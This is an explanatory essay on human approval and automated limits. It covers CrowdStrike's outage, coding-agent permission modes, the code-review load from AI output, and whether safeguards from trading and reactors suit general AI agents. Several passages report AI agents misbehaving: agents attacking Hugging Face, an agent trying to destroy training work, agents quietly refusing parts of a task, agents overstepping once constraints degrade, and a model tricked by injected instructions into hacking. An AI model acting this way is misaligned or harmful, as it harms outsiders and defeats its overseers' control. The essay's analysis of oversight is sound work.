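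Knight Capital's failure also came from a hidden defect that was harmless until somebody sent it a new kind of input. Knight's defect was on one of eight servers, while CrowdStrike's was on every Windows computer with a recent version of its program.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27, after 78 minutes. That protected computers that had not yet received it, but most of the crashed computers crashed again on restarting, before they could download the correction. Somebody usually had to start each one in a special mode and delete the file. If the disk was encrypted, they first had to find and type in a 48-digit recovery key. At 15 minutes a machine, repairing 8.5 million machines would take about 2.1 million hours, or a year's work for about 1,000 people. By CrowdStrike's count, about 97% of its Windows installations were running again on 25 July and 99% on 29 July. Delta Air Lines cancelled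 about 7,000 flights and estimated its losses at about $500 million.

The update was easy to reverse, but its effects were hard to reverse because that required a working computer at the other end. Microsoft's "Undo" for a contained laptop avoids this problem as long as the system that manages the containment is still running.

CrowdStrike now sends out these files in stages, beginning with its own computers and a small group of others, and lets customers delay them. It also added a check that would have stopped Falcon from reading the missing value. Microsoft says it also introduces new detectors in stages. If CrowdStrike had first sent the July file to 1% of the affected computers and waited an hour, the fault would have crashed about 85,000 machines instead of 8.5 million.

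With staged release, 99% of customers get each new protection an hour later. That delay hardly matters against attackers who need a day to start exploiting a newly published flaw, but it would have been far too long against Slammer. Staged release therefore relies on the assumption that most attacks will be slower than Slammer, and the record since 2003 supports that assumption.

### How much to leave to software

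The strongest calls for automation come from companies that sell it. Google Cloud (2026) argues that the 22-second hand-off makes human-speed triage (sorting alerts by urgency) obsolete. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike says that security teams must be faster than attackers to win. Google sells security software and Mandiant's services, CrowdStrike sells its Falcon software and human threat hunting, and Microsoft sells both Defender and Windows, the operating system that all three companies protect.

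Their interest doesn't make them wrong. Slammer shows that human response can be useless against a worm, and a 27-second breakout leaves no time for a person to approve a response. But an intruder who has reached a second computer still has more to do, and cutting off both machines after ten minutes may prevent nearly all the damage. The 22-second figure supports Kutscher's more modest advice to treat routine malware alerts as urgent and deal with them before an attacker starts working by hand.

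Others want a person to approve any action that would disrupt the business. One reason is the false-alarm arithmetic. Another is that attackers can learn the rules and use the automated defence against the company. An intruder who can make administrators' accounts look compromised may get the software to lock out the people who would respond to the attack.

If a person must approve containment, the intruder carries on while the person on call is asleep. When the software disconnects the computer first, it stays offline until somebody reviews the case, which is the better default for a laptop. For a server that the business can't do without, a company could use containment that expires after, say, 20 minutes unless an analyst confirms it. That delays the intruder while the analyst investigates, and a false alarm at night can't stop the business until morning.

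Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) puts more weight on preventing intrusions. After the Zero Energy results, its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, cautioned that they did not show that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he advised organisations to take systems off the internet unless they need to be there, fix flaws within hours, and be able to isolate compromised systems while keeping critical services running. He acknowledged that this advice was not new.

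The Slammer worm supports his view, since it could not infect a computer that had the fix. Kutscher also supports it. He writes that the vast majority of successful intrusions still come from basic human and organisational failures, and that he would not call 2025 the year when AI directly caused breaches. This deserves some weight because his company sells AI-powered defence and so has a commercial interest in emphasising AI attacks.

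Fixing flaws quickly has limits. Mandiant estimates that attackers now begin to exploit a flaw, on average, seven days before a fix exists. Where someone has published a working demonstration of an attack, 88% of the exploitation that CrowdStrike saw in the first half of 2026 came within 48 hours. An organisation that installs every update within hours also has little time to test it, which is how a fault like CrowdStrike's spreads. Taking a system off the internet avoids both problems, because it works against undiscovered flaws and doesn't depend on an update.

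Prevention also lowers the share of automatic containments that are correct. If better security cuts the hostile events in the example from ten a day to one, the software still contains 100 computers wrongly each day but only one rightly. The company is much safer, but it has more reason to ask for a second sign of trouble or a person's approval before the software disconnects anything important.

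A company that can restore its files from backups loses days of work instead of the files themselves, so it has more room to let an analyst spend ten minutes on a doubtful alarm. Backups don't help against an intruder who copies data and leaves. Ransomware gangs now try to destroy backups before demanding money, and Kutscher recommends keeping them separate from the main network's accounts, in storage that nobody can alter.

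## AI agents and human approval

Human approval should be easier to keep for AI coding agents than in trading, missile defence or cyber defence, because a programmer whose agent is fixing a web page has no opponent to keep up with. If the agent asks for permission while the programmer is at lunch, it waits, and usually nothing gets worse in the meantime. Figures for 2025 and 2026 show that people are giving up much of this approval anyway, mainly because agents produce more than people can check.

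Most of the evidence concerns software development, which accounted for nearly half of the roughly one million agent actions sampled for Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Much of the evidence also comes from the companies that sell the agents. According to *When AI Builds AI* (January 2026), a report by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the evidence on how far AI has automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosures by companies.

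### How a coding agent asks for permission

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for the user's approval by default before it ran any command or changed any file, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. To fix a bug that charges some customers twice, the agent might edit three files, run the tests four times, install an update and submit the result. The user would then have to answer nine prompts.

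The programmer can put the test command on an allowed list, which leaves five prompts. Such a list is a pre-set limit, and how much it restricts the agent depends on its entries. A rule that allows one particular test is narrow, but one that allows any Python program lets the agent do almost anything, because such a program can delete files or send data elsewhere.

Automatic approval, which Anthropic calls auto mode, replaces the prompts with a classifier, a program that sorts actions as safe or risky before they run. It is meant to block actions that are destructive, irreversible or directed at systems outside the user's own. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking about each action. Users can also switch off all permission checks, or confine the agent to a sandbox, an isolated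 space where it can do little damage but which needs new settings whenever the agent has to do something new.

People can still review an agent's finished work, whatever the agent was allowed to do while producing it. Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, which colleagues read, comment on and accept before it is merged into the shared code.

| Arrangement | What a person decides | The person's role |
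| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt for each action | Whether each edit or command goes ahead | In the loop |
| Allowed list | Which kinds of command need no prompt | In the loop for the rest |
| Automatic approval | What to do when the agent asks after a block | On the loop, if watching |
| No permission checks | Nothing, except when to interrupt | On the loop, if watching |
| Review of finished work | Whether the change joins the shared code | In the loop for the result |

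Reviewing at the end works well for code because programmers can restore any earlier version. In Anthropic's sample, 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, and about 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. Both figures are rough because Claude did the classifying and could see only part of each customer's system.

### Approving 97% of prompts

Claude Code's users approve 97% of the prompts they see, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless, because if one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them.

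Other figures make carelessness a more likely explanation. By June 2026 about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without a permission prompt, and many of these rules covered programs such as Python. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks switched off.

By contrast, when Claude Code presented a plan before starting work, users rejected it 39% of the time. Some of them probably wanted a different approach rather than seeing any danger. But people do seem to engage more with a single question about what the agent should do than with the fiftieth request to approve a command. Patriot's commanders could engage in a similar way with the choice of operating mode.

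To measure how well people check approval prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm and gave them coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which could not actually run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused the command about 17% of the time when it appeared early in a session, and about 5% of the time after they had seen 50 or more prompts.

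The classifier missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only six of these, so having a person check everything the classifier let through would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943. Real reviewers might catch more than the testers did if they saw fewer prompts.

Anthropic sells the agent and gains when customers let it work for longer. The testers probably also did worse than programmers guarding their own files would, because a wrong approval did the testers no harm. The fall from 17% to 5% may partly reflect who the testers were, since people who click quickly reach 50 prompts sooner. The published results also don't include how often the classifier would have blocked harmless commands. Still, programmers could be five times as good as the testers at spotting dangerous commands and still do worse than the software.

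The company's figures from real use are weaker evidence. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic approval. But users choose the mode, and may well choose manual approval when the work is risky. Another limitation is that an AI model graded the harm.

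Anthropic made automatic approval the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August 2026. It still advises users to personally review an agent's high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on.

### What experienced users do

People approve less by hand as they get used to the agent. In Anthropic's data from late 2025 and early 2026, users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions the share was over 40%. They also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is the stretch of work between the user's instruction and the moment the agent stops.)

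Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving each step to watching and stepping in. Traders and air defence crews made the same move earlier, from in the loop to on the loop, though users of AI agents chose it individually.

The reasons for interrupting make the comparison less reassuring. In 32% of cases the user supplied missing technical information or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Stopping a dangerous action was not among the common reasons. Interruptions are useful evidence that people are paying attention to whether the work is going well, but they provide little evidence of whether anyone would catch a rare and harmful command.

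Most turns are too short for attention to wander, with a median of about 45 seconds. The longest one in 1,000 grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then became somewhat shorter. People were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex, probably because approving each step becomes impractical when there are hundreds.

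Some users decide how closely to supervise an agent by the consequences of a mistake. One engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, a collection of customers' experiences, uses automatic approval for all his coding and typically has three or four sessions open at once. When the agent reviews a colleague's pull request on his behalf, he goes back to checking each action. He is a single satisfied customer, chosen by the company that sells the product, but his rule is sensible because a mistake in a review affects other people.

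### A billion decisions in a month

AI companies themselves run far more agents than the engineer with three or four sessions. At any moment in August 2026, Anthropic had roughly 30,000 agents running on its main internal platform, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The company screened every action before it ran, making more than a billion decisions that month, and blocked about one in 47,000 actions.

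If both figures cover the same agents, each agent took an action about every 80 seconds. One person could easily keep up with one agent at that pace, but all the agents together took about 370 actions a second. Spending ten seconds checking each of a billion actions would take 2.8 million hours, a month's work for about 17,000 people. So the difficulty is the review load described at the start, and reviewers would face hardly any of the pressure to react quickly that a Patriot crew does.

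There were about 21,000 blocked actions in the month, or nearly 700 a day, so a team of four or five could review them all at two minutes each. Anthropic also has monitoring that flags suspicious activity for people to review, according to Yeni Şafak's *Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic AI research*. But people who see only what the software flags have to rely on it to have classified everything else correctly. The number of blocks does not show how many harmful actions got through or how many harmless ones the software stopped.

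OpenAI has a similar imbalance. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that by mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. That is about 25 hours of agent work per eight-hour day, so a researcher who did nothing but watch could follow only about a third of it. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that the figure measures the work handed to agents and doesn't mean that each researcher's agents could replace three colleagues.

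People were still needed on the longer tasks. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had involved at least one human intervention. METR, an independent evaluator, studied Anthropic from August to October 2026 and came to a compatible conclusion. According to a summary by Globaia, it found that AI was speeding up the company's research mainly by helping researchers, and could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself.

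When an agent gets stuck and needs help, somebody has to look at what it has been doing, which creates supervision that nobody designed. As agents improve, people have less reason to look. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic employees' hardest tasks doubled while the number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes this as a system that could choose its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision. A company that reaches that goal will have to check its agents deliberately, because checking will no longer happen as a side effect of helping them.

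### Twice as many pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the best independent evidence on what happens to code review. It studies a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that he wanted AI to double engineers' output, measured in merged pull requests, within a year. The researchers, mostly from Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

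The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. By then, AI wrote about 90% of them, according to the company's own labels. Not all of the increase was due to AI. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use the tools with that of colleagues in the same months, and estimated that AI multiplied output by about 1.5. They are more confident that AI increased output than they are about the size of the increase.

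The company also had more developers, so its total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times the earlier level. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines.

The table applies the reported shares to a company that started with 1,000 pull requests a month.

| Pull requests a month | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
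| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 390 | 650 |
| Reviewed by a person without comment | 500 | 1,460 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 110 | 990 |
| Total | 1,000 | 3,100 |

There were 1.5 times as many reviewers, but the number of commented reviews per reviewer hardly changed. This matches He and colleagues' direct finding that the median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while silent approvals roughly doubled. People did about as much careful reviewing as before, and nearly all the extra work passed with a silent approval or without any human review.

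AI tools filled the gap, reviewing about 19% of pull requests at first and 84% by the end. Late in the period, the company also began to allow some changes with only an AI review.

The consequences look mild so far. The share of reverts, in which programmers undo a merged change, usually because it caused a problem, fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, which the researchers call essentially flat, but this means the share of changes never merged rose from 9% to 15%. Reviewers, human or automatic, may have rejected more poor work, and developers may have abandoned more changes because each took less effort to produce.

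He and colleagues conclude only that there was no sudden drop in quality. Reverts are a weak measure of harm, because somebody has to notice a fault before undoing it, and fewer people were now looking. A security flaw or badly organised code can stay unnoticed for years. The company was also close to an ideal case, with unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new projects.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that the company's engineers were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company acknowledges that lines of code almost certainly overstate the productivity gain. It warned that human review would hold up AI development if people couldn't read code as fast as Claude wrote it. The Decoder reported that this had already happened at Anthropic.

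An automated reviewer now checks every proposed code change at Anthropic. The company tested it against past failures of claude.ai and estimated that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind them. That is an improvement, since very good engineers had missed those bugs, but the reviewer would still have missed about two-thirds.

It is unclear whether these checks will keep up. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, argue that existing data, mostly tests of what AI models can do, may not show whether people's ability to oversee AI research is keeping pace as that research speeds up, and they propose measures for companies to track.

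### How long trouble went unnoticed

A check made before an action can prevent the harm altogether. Anthropic describes a long session in which Claude tried to stop processes on about 2,000 of the company's computing units and delete other units, which would have destroyed training work in progress on hundreds of chips. A classifier flagged the commands before they ran.

When no check stops an action, people can take days to notice it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, from 11 to 13 July 2026. OpenAI discovered the attack on 20 July, nine days after it began and a week after it ended. Nine days is shorter than the 14-day median in Mandiant's cases, but OpenAI was running its own agents on its own machines and could read their records at any time.

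A smaller case at Anthropic lasted three days. According to a summary on the investment site Webull, agents refused to do parts of a task, and nobody noticed until a person reviewed the work by hand. As far as the summary shows, it harmed no outsiders. The case matters because the agents' output apparently looked normal enough that nobody checked it sooner.

Two cases are too few for an average, and companies know only about the problems they eventually find. In both cases, though, the delay was in detection. OpenAI shut down the service it used for training on the same day it discovered the problem, so a faster response would have saved hours at most, while an earlier alert could have saved a week.

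### The pauses of August and September

OpenAI restored the training service with significant new restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and disclosed the pause in August. The computing power it used for this training fell sharply.

On 7 August the company imposed a further restriction, allowing staff to run Astra, then unreleased, only in more secure research environments. Early evidence had suggested that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the loss. These figures imply that, for every 100 chips allocated beforehand, Astra-class models went from roughly 25 to 10 and other models from 75 to 87. The total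 fell by only about 2%.

OpenAI pointed this out itself, and argued that discussions about the pace of AI should cover what happens to computing power when new controls apply to it. The restriction worked if the aim was to keep one risky model in a safer place, but it did very little to slow AI research in general. The July shutdown slowed research more because it affected the shared infrastructure that all the training used.

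Anthropic also paused some of its higher-risk training for several weeks, according to its post of 31 August. In late September, after further incidents involving its agents, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra was ready for AISI's tests by 1 December, so OpenAI either resumed within about two months or had done most of that model's training before the pause.

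### Calls to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for government regulation of AI and asking the industry to support a broader slowdown. *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, by the Bloomberg reporter Ghaffary, describes the reactions. President Trump dismissed fears about the technology as "a hoax" and rejected new rules. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also urged slowing down, but he and Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, argued that companies would pace AI safely by themselves. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said AI companies should rely on independent evaluators and advisers to make sure their models are safe.

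Amodei's case for coordination assumes that AI companies are in the same kind of race as trading firms, where a firm that slows down alone loses to the others. Huang and Altman can point out that OpenAI and Anthropic both paused that summer although no law required it. Critics of self-regulation can answer that OpenAI paused after an attack on another company, and that the pause lasted two weeks.

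The evidence on everyday approval supports the view that competition is eroding it. The company that He and colleagues studied set a target for output but none for review, and output rose while review became less thorough. Anthropic promotes automatic approval partly by saying that business customers who use it complete about 25% more pull requests, and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, also has an automatic mode. A programmer who reads every command will finish less work than a colleague who doesn't.

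But competition is only part of the explanation. If the tester study is even roughly right, the approvals people are giving up caught few dangerous commands, and replacing them with software may make users safer. Giving up human review of finished work is a greater loss, because people still write useful comments when they have time, and the automated reviewer would have missed most of the bugs behind Anthropic's past failures.

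The pauses show that companies will give up some speed once a risk has become obvious, but neither company brought back human approval for each action. OpenAI used the time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring, and Anthropic announced on 22 October that automatic approval would become the default in most of its Claude apps. Both companies paused at about the same time and for only weeks, so neither has yet had to find out what happens if it stays paused while a rival continues.

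## Do these limits carry over to general-purpose AI?

AI companies already use some of the controls that traders and engineers developed, such as lists of permitted actions, automatic blocks and pauses. But those controls were made for machines that did one job. A trading program can only trade, whereas an agent with access to e-mail, code and payments can do much of what an office worker does, including things its owner did not foresee.

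In *AI and financial stability* (2025), the economist Jon Danielsson of the London School of Economics argues that a circuit breaker suspends trading, but a bank can't simply switch off an AI system that the rest of its business needs, and the system may learn to anticipate attempts to switch it off. The Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain makes a similar case about agents in general in the podcast *Jonathan Zittrain on Controlling AI Agents* (Zittrain, Frazier and Patja, 2024). The programs in the Flash Crash followed fixed rules in a limited domain, whereas an agent receives a goal and works out the steps itself. It can act far outside the window where somebody typed the request, and may keep running after that person has forgotten about it.

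### Six conditions

If these critics are right, people kept fast machines within bounds because of conditions that general-purpose agents may not meet:

1. The machine had few kinds of action.
2. A number tracked the risk, such as a firm's position, a share price or the neutron flux in a reactor.
3. The machine had a safe state.
4. People could undo the harm or pay for it.
5. Every action passed through one venue or authority.
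6. People set the limits when they had time to think.

| Field | Few kinds of action | Risk shows in a number | Safe state | Repairable harm | One venue or authority | Time to set limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trading | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Mostly | Within one exchange | Yes |
| Air defence | Yes | No | No | No | On one side only | Yes |
| Cyber defence | Mostly | Partly | For a laptop, but not a hospital's records server | Partly | Within one company | Yes |
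| Reactors | Yes | Yes | Yes, with cooling | No | Yes | Yes |
| Power grids | Yes | Partly | Not for a whole grid | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Trains | Yes | Yes | In most places | No | Yes | Yes |

No field met all six, so they can't all be necessary. Trains and reactors can do irreparable harm but have a safe state. Trading has no safe state, because stopping a firm's programs leaves it with whatever it has already bought. A 2013 Risk.net article, *Kill switches may lead to systemic risk, expert warns*, reported fears that the kill switches regulators wanted after Knight's loss could backfire. But money can repair most of the damage from bad trades.

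Air defence has neither advantage, because a Patriot crew can cause deaths by firing or by holding fire. In cyber defence, whether the advantages hold depends on the computer, because disconnecting a hospital's records server can hurt patients even if an intruder really is inside.

A numerical limit helps only if it is set on a quantity that tracks the danger. Spain's load shedding responded to frequency, but the problem was voltage, and each of Knight's faulty orders had an ordinary price and size. Time to think is the only condition that every field met, yet Knight never connected its $2 million limit to anything, and Citigroup left a pandemic threshold in place for two years.

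The six conditions are therefore more useful as questions than as requirements. The most important questions are whether anyone can measure the danger as it builds up, and whether there is a harmless way to stop or a way to repair the damage.

### Refunding 300 customers

Suppose an online shop finds that a billing error charged 300 customers twice in March, by about $40 each. The owner asks an AI agent to correct the code, refund the customers and write to them. The refunds should come to $12,000. Before the agent starts, the owner sets these limits:

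- **Spending caps:** $100 for any one refund and $15,000 in total.
- **Permissions:** refunds go only to the card that paid, and e-mails only to the shop's customers.
- **Rate limits:** 100 refunds and 100 e-mails an hour.
- **Staged release:** the new code serves 1% of shoppers for a day, and a person checks the first ten refunds and e-mails before the rest go out.

The payment, e-mail and code systems enforce these limits, so the agent can't exceed them even if it tries.

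| Error | What stops it | Harm before then |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent mistakes 4,000 cents for $4,000 | Cap on one refund | None |
| It selects all 12,000 customers who bought something in March | Check of the first ten | About $400 |
| It does the same and nobody checks the first ten | Cap on the total, after 375 refunds | $15,000, nearly all of it paid wrongly |
| The new code stops shoppers from paying | Staged release | A day's orders from 1% of shoppers |
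| Text hidden in a customer's complaint tells the agent to send a stranger the customer list | Permission to write only to customers | None, unless the stranger is a customer |

The rate limits give the other controls time to work, though they don't catch any of these errors by themselves. At 100 refunds an hour, the agent would take nearly four hours to reach the $15,000 cap, and somebody may notice before then. Without a rate limit, it could reach the cap in seconds.

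The hidden message is the most worrying entry, because the attacker can get round the permission by becoming a customer with a cheap purchase. According to the survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a single planted instruction can lead a workplace agent to send mass e-mails, delete data or misuse passwords.

Some errors break no limit. For example, the agent might apologise to each customer and promise a $50 credit. Across 300 customers that comes to $15,000, as much as the whole refund budget, but the payment system records nothing until customers claim the credits. The person who reads the first ten e-mails would catch the promise there, but not if the agent first made it in the eleventh.

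Or the agent might refund the right number of people but some of the wrong people. Say 60 of the 300 customers it refunded had bought the same item twice on purpose, and it missed 60 others whom the shop had charged twice by mistake. The total would still be $12,000. A random check of ten refunds would have about a 90% chance of including at least one mistake, but the checker couldn't recognise it without asking the customer.

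The agent might also copy the customer list to a shared folder to analyse it, then open the folder to outside access so that another program can read the file. It may have permission for both steps, but together they make the list public. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) warns that operations that look safe can cause harm in combination, and that an agent with a user's level of control may set off no alarm. Burak Oktenli, who researches the control of autonomous systems, makes the same point about weapons in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, arguing that a control that checks each action separately can't detect where the sequence is heading.

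### Payments, code and e-mail

The payment part of the task meets most of the six conditions. A refund has an amount, a recipient and a date, and the harm it could do can be measured mostly in money. Every refund also goes through one system that can block it. A trading firm's order checks would work here with little change.

Code is harder to judge, because a program can do almost anything, but the owner can test it, release it gradually and restore the previous version. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report prepared for the Australian government, calls software something of an exception. Programs can check the results and errors show up quickly, whereas legal work needs a qualified person's assessment and a long-term plan may have no correct answer to compare it with.

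E-mail meets almost none of the conditions. A message can contain a promise, an insult, a secret or a contract, and these can't be distinguished by a number. The shop can't recall or control a message once a customer has read it. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems in which one organisation governs every agent from shared platforms with agreed rules and from the open internet, where nobody is in charge. Much of the refund task belongs in the first and easiest of these settings, but if customers have agents that answer their e-mail, the shop's agent is already dealing with systems that its owner can't inspect or stop.

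The owner had time to set limits but couldn't list every mistake the agent might make. Zittrain thinks writing down every restriction might take more effort than telling the agent exactly how to do the job, which would defeat the purpose of having an agent. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says more generally that developers typically can't anticipate and test every use in open-ended settings.

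Testing the agent on other refund jobs helps less than one might expect. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to fly a simulated drone and a language-model agent to handle customer records. Each learned by imitating either a teacher that avoided risks or one that didn't. The agents imitated both teachers about equally well on the training tasks, but on new tasks they were considerably worse at imitating the safe one. The researchers argue that this gap is partly inherent, because how to do a task safely depends on the task in a more complicated way than how to do it at all. The study covered only two kinds of agent, but its result is a reason to keep the payment cap after a successful trial.

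### Agents that can wait

One reply to the sceptics is that most agent work isn't urgent. The shop's customers have been waiting for their money since March, so holding the refunds overnight until the owner has looked at them makes almost no difference. Oktenli wants systems to wait for a fixed period before any high-stakes action and abort if authorisation doesn't come. Under this rule, an agent is in a safe state whenever nobody answers, unlike a Patriot battery under attack.

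Agents are also slow compared with the software that checks them. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) reports that TradingAgents, an academic trading system built on language models, took over four minutes to make a decision. A simple program can reject an order in a fraction of a second. At Knight, the faulty router was as fast as any check could have been and much faster than the staff. With a system like TradingAgents, even a person may have time to step in if they are watching only one agent.

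This reply is strong for a single job like the refunds and weaker for work that a business needs every day. Suppose 20 people at the shop used to answer 2,000 messages a day, and an agent and two people now do the work. If the shop pauses the agent for a day, the two people can answer 200 messages and the other 1,800 wait. A pause would have caused little disruption in the week the agent arrived, when all 20 people were still there, but it became more disruptive as they left. So a safe state can disappear even if nobody changes the agent. Danielsson expects something like this in banks, where automation may eliminate many junior risk and operations jobs and weaken the capacity for oversight over time.

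Rivals run agents too. Paul Scharre led the Pentagon team that wrote the first American policy on autonomous weapons. In a conversation with 80,000 Hours, he recalls the former deputy defence secretary Robert Work asking how the United States should respond if its competitors hand decisions to machines that decide faster but badly. Scharre expects strong pressure to take people out of the loop in at least some kinds of fighting, and says he doesn't know how anyone could put a speed limit on war.

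A shop is under less pressure to act fast, because few customers will leave over a refund that arrives tomorrow instead of today. It competes more on labour costs than on speed. A rival that pays nobody to check refunds can charge slightly lower prices, even if its AI agent is no faster.

### Agents that can ask

A relay can't assess whether its settings suit the situation, but an AI agent that finds 12,000 customers on a list that should have 300 might stop and ask the owner, even if no one has written a rule for that case. If Citigroup's order screen had been able to ask the trader whether he or she really wanted a $444 billion sale, that might have helped more than the 711 warnings did.

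Scharre doubts that AI can handle loose instructions as well as people do. A commander can tell soldiers to defend themselves but not to start a war, and trust them to work out what that means. Scharre cites Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 saw five American missiles on his warning system and reported a malfunction, partly because an attack with only five missiles made no sense. He thinks an automated system would have done whatever its programmers told it to. His interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, replied that this describes older software better than language models, which developers can train to be cautious and which seem to have some sense of the stakes.

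Rodriguez is right that the models can reason about such cases, but it is hard to rely on them to do so. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) describes tests in which agents had legitimate tasks that they could finish without breaking any rule, but had a chance to overstep partway through. The rate of overstepping rose from 0% to 55% when both the agent's constraints had degraded and an unsafe action was available. Pressure to reach the goal made this only somewhat worse.

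An agent can lose its constraints through compaction, in which software shortens the record of a long job so that the agent can keep working from it. Agents stayed safe when the shortened record kept the constraints and overstepped far more often when it left them out. In the refund task, compaction could remove the initial instruction not to write to anyone before Monday by the afternoon. The $100 cap would still apply because the payment system enforces it.

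An agent that understands language can also be easier to fool than a relay. Oktenli describes a cyberattack disclosed in November 2025, in which attackers convinced a model that it was carrying out an authorised defensive exercise. The model then did most of the work of breaking into about 30 organisations. He therefore wants a separate mechanism, which nobody can sway by argument, to decide whether an action is authorised.

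Danielsson adds that AI tends to have the least knowledge in the situations where people need it most. Financial crises are rare, one in 43 years by his figure, so an AI system has little data from which to learn how one unfolds. In an unfamiliar crisis, an agent may not detect its own uncertainty, and then it would not ask for guidance.

These problems arise when agents overstep by accident or because somebody misleads them. A more capable system might also resist correction, as the theory behind correctable AI predicts. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds the evidence for loss of control in current systems weak, but doesn't rule it out, since the behaviour may appear only in systems more capable than any yet tested. The attack on Hugging Face doesn't show whether the agents would have resisted being stopped, because OpenAI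 didn't notice the attack in time to try.

### Limits on the parts

People who accept all this can still argue that nobody needs to set limits on everything an agent does. The shop's owner can't foresee what the agent will write, but can make sure it never pays out more than $15,000. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor list many ways to control AI besides human approval, including audits, monitoring, fail-safes and giving a system only the access it needs. According to a critical reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, they expect controlling AI to make up a growing share of people's jobs. In *Useful Is Not Governable*, the newsletter writer meelod draws a similar lesson from finance, that once systems act, governing them shifts from approving each action to designing the conditions under which they can act.

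Some experimental evidence supports this. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* simulated a market with 400 agents, using three different language models in turn. Hard limits, combined with fast fixed rules that ran without the model, removed the crashes that the agents caused or worsened. The researchers also concluded that an agent which reaches its limit should stop trading and keep its position. If many agents hold the same share and each sells at its limit, the sales push the price down to the next agent's limit, as stop-loss orders can. The study covered only one simulated market, in which limits on orders cover nearly everything an agent can do, so it is weak evidence about agents that use e-mail.

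The main answer to this reply is that many agents can do damage together while each stays within its limits. Zittrain describes a used book, worth perhaps $20, that Michael Eisen found on Amazon for about $2.4 million. Apparently, one seller's program set its price at 99% of a second seller's, and the second seller's program set its price about 30% above the first's. Each round multiplied the price by 0.99 × 1.3, or about 1.29. At one round a day, $20 becomes $2.4 million in about 46 days. Both rules made sense by themselves, since the first seller wanted to be cheapest and the second probably planned to buy the first's copy if an order came in.

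Amazon could have stopped this with the right kind of price band. A limit of 50% on daily price changes would never have been triggered, because the price rose only 29% a day. A ceiling at ten times the original price would have been triggered on the tenth day.

Atanasoff, a marketing executive quoted by IT Brew (2025), imagines a worse case, in which retailers' agents respond to a tariff announcement by ordering 12 months of stock from whichever vendor is cheapest. If 1,000 retailers that normally order a month's stock at a time all do this, vendors receive a year's orders at once and prices soar, even though no agent has exceeded its owner's budget. He notes that such marketplaces have no circuit breakers. Schneier on Security's *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* (2025) warns that millions or billions of agents of different kinds, each doing what its owner intended,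 could together cause something like a flash crash outside finance.

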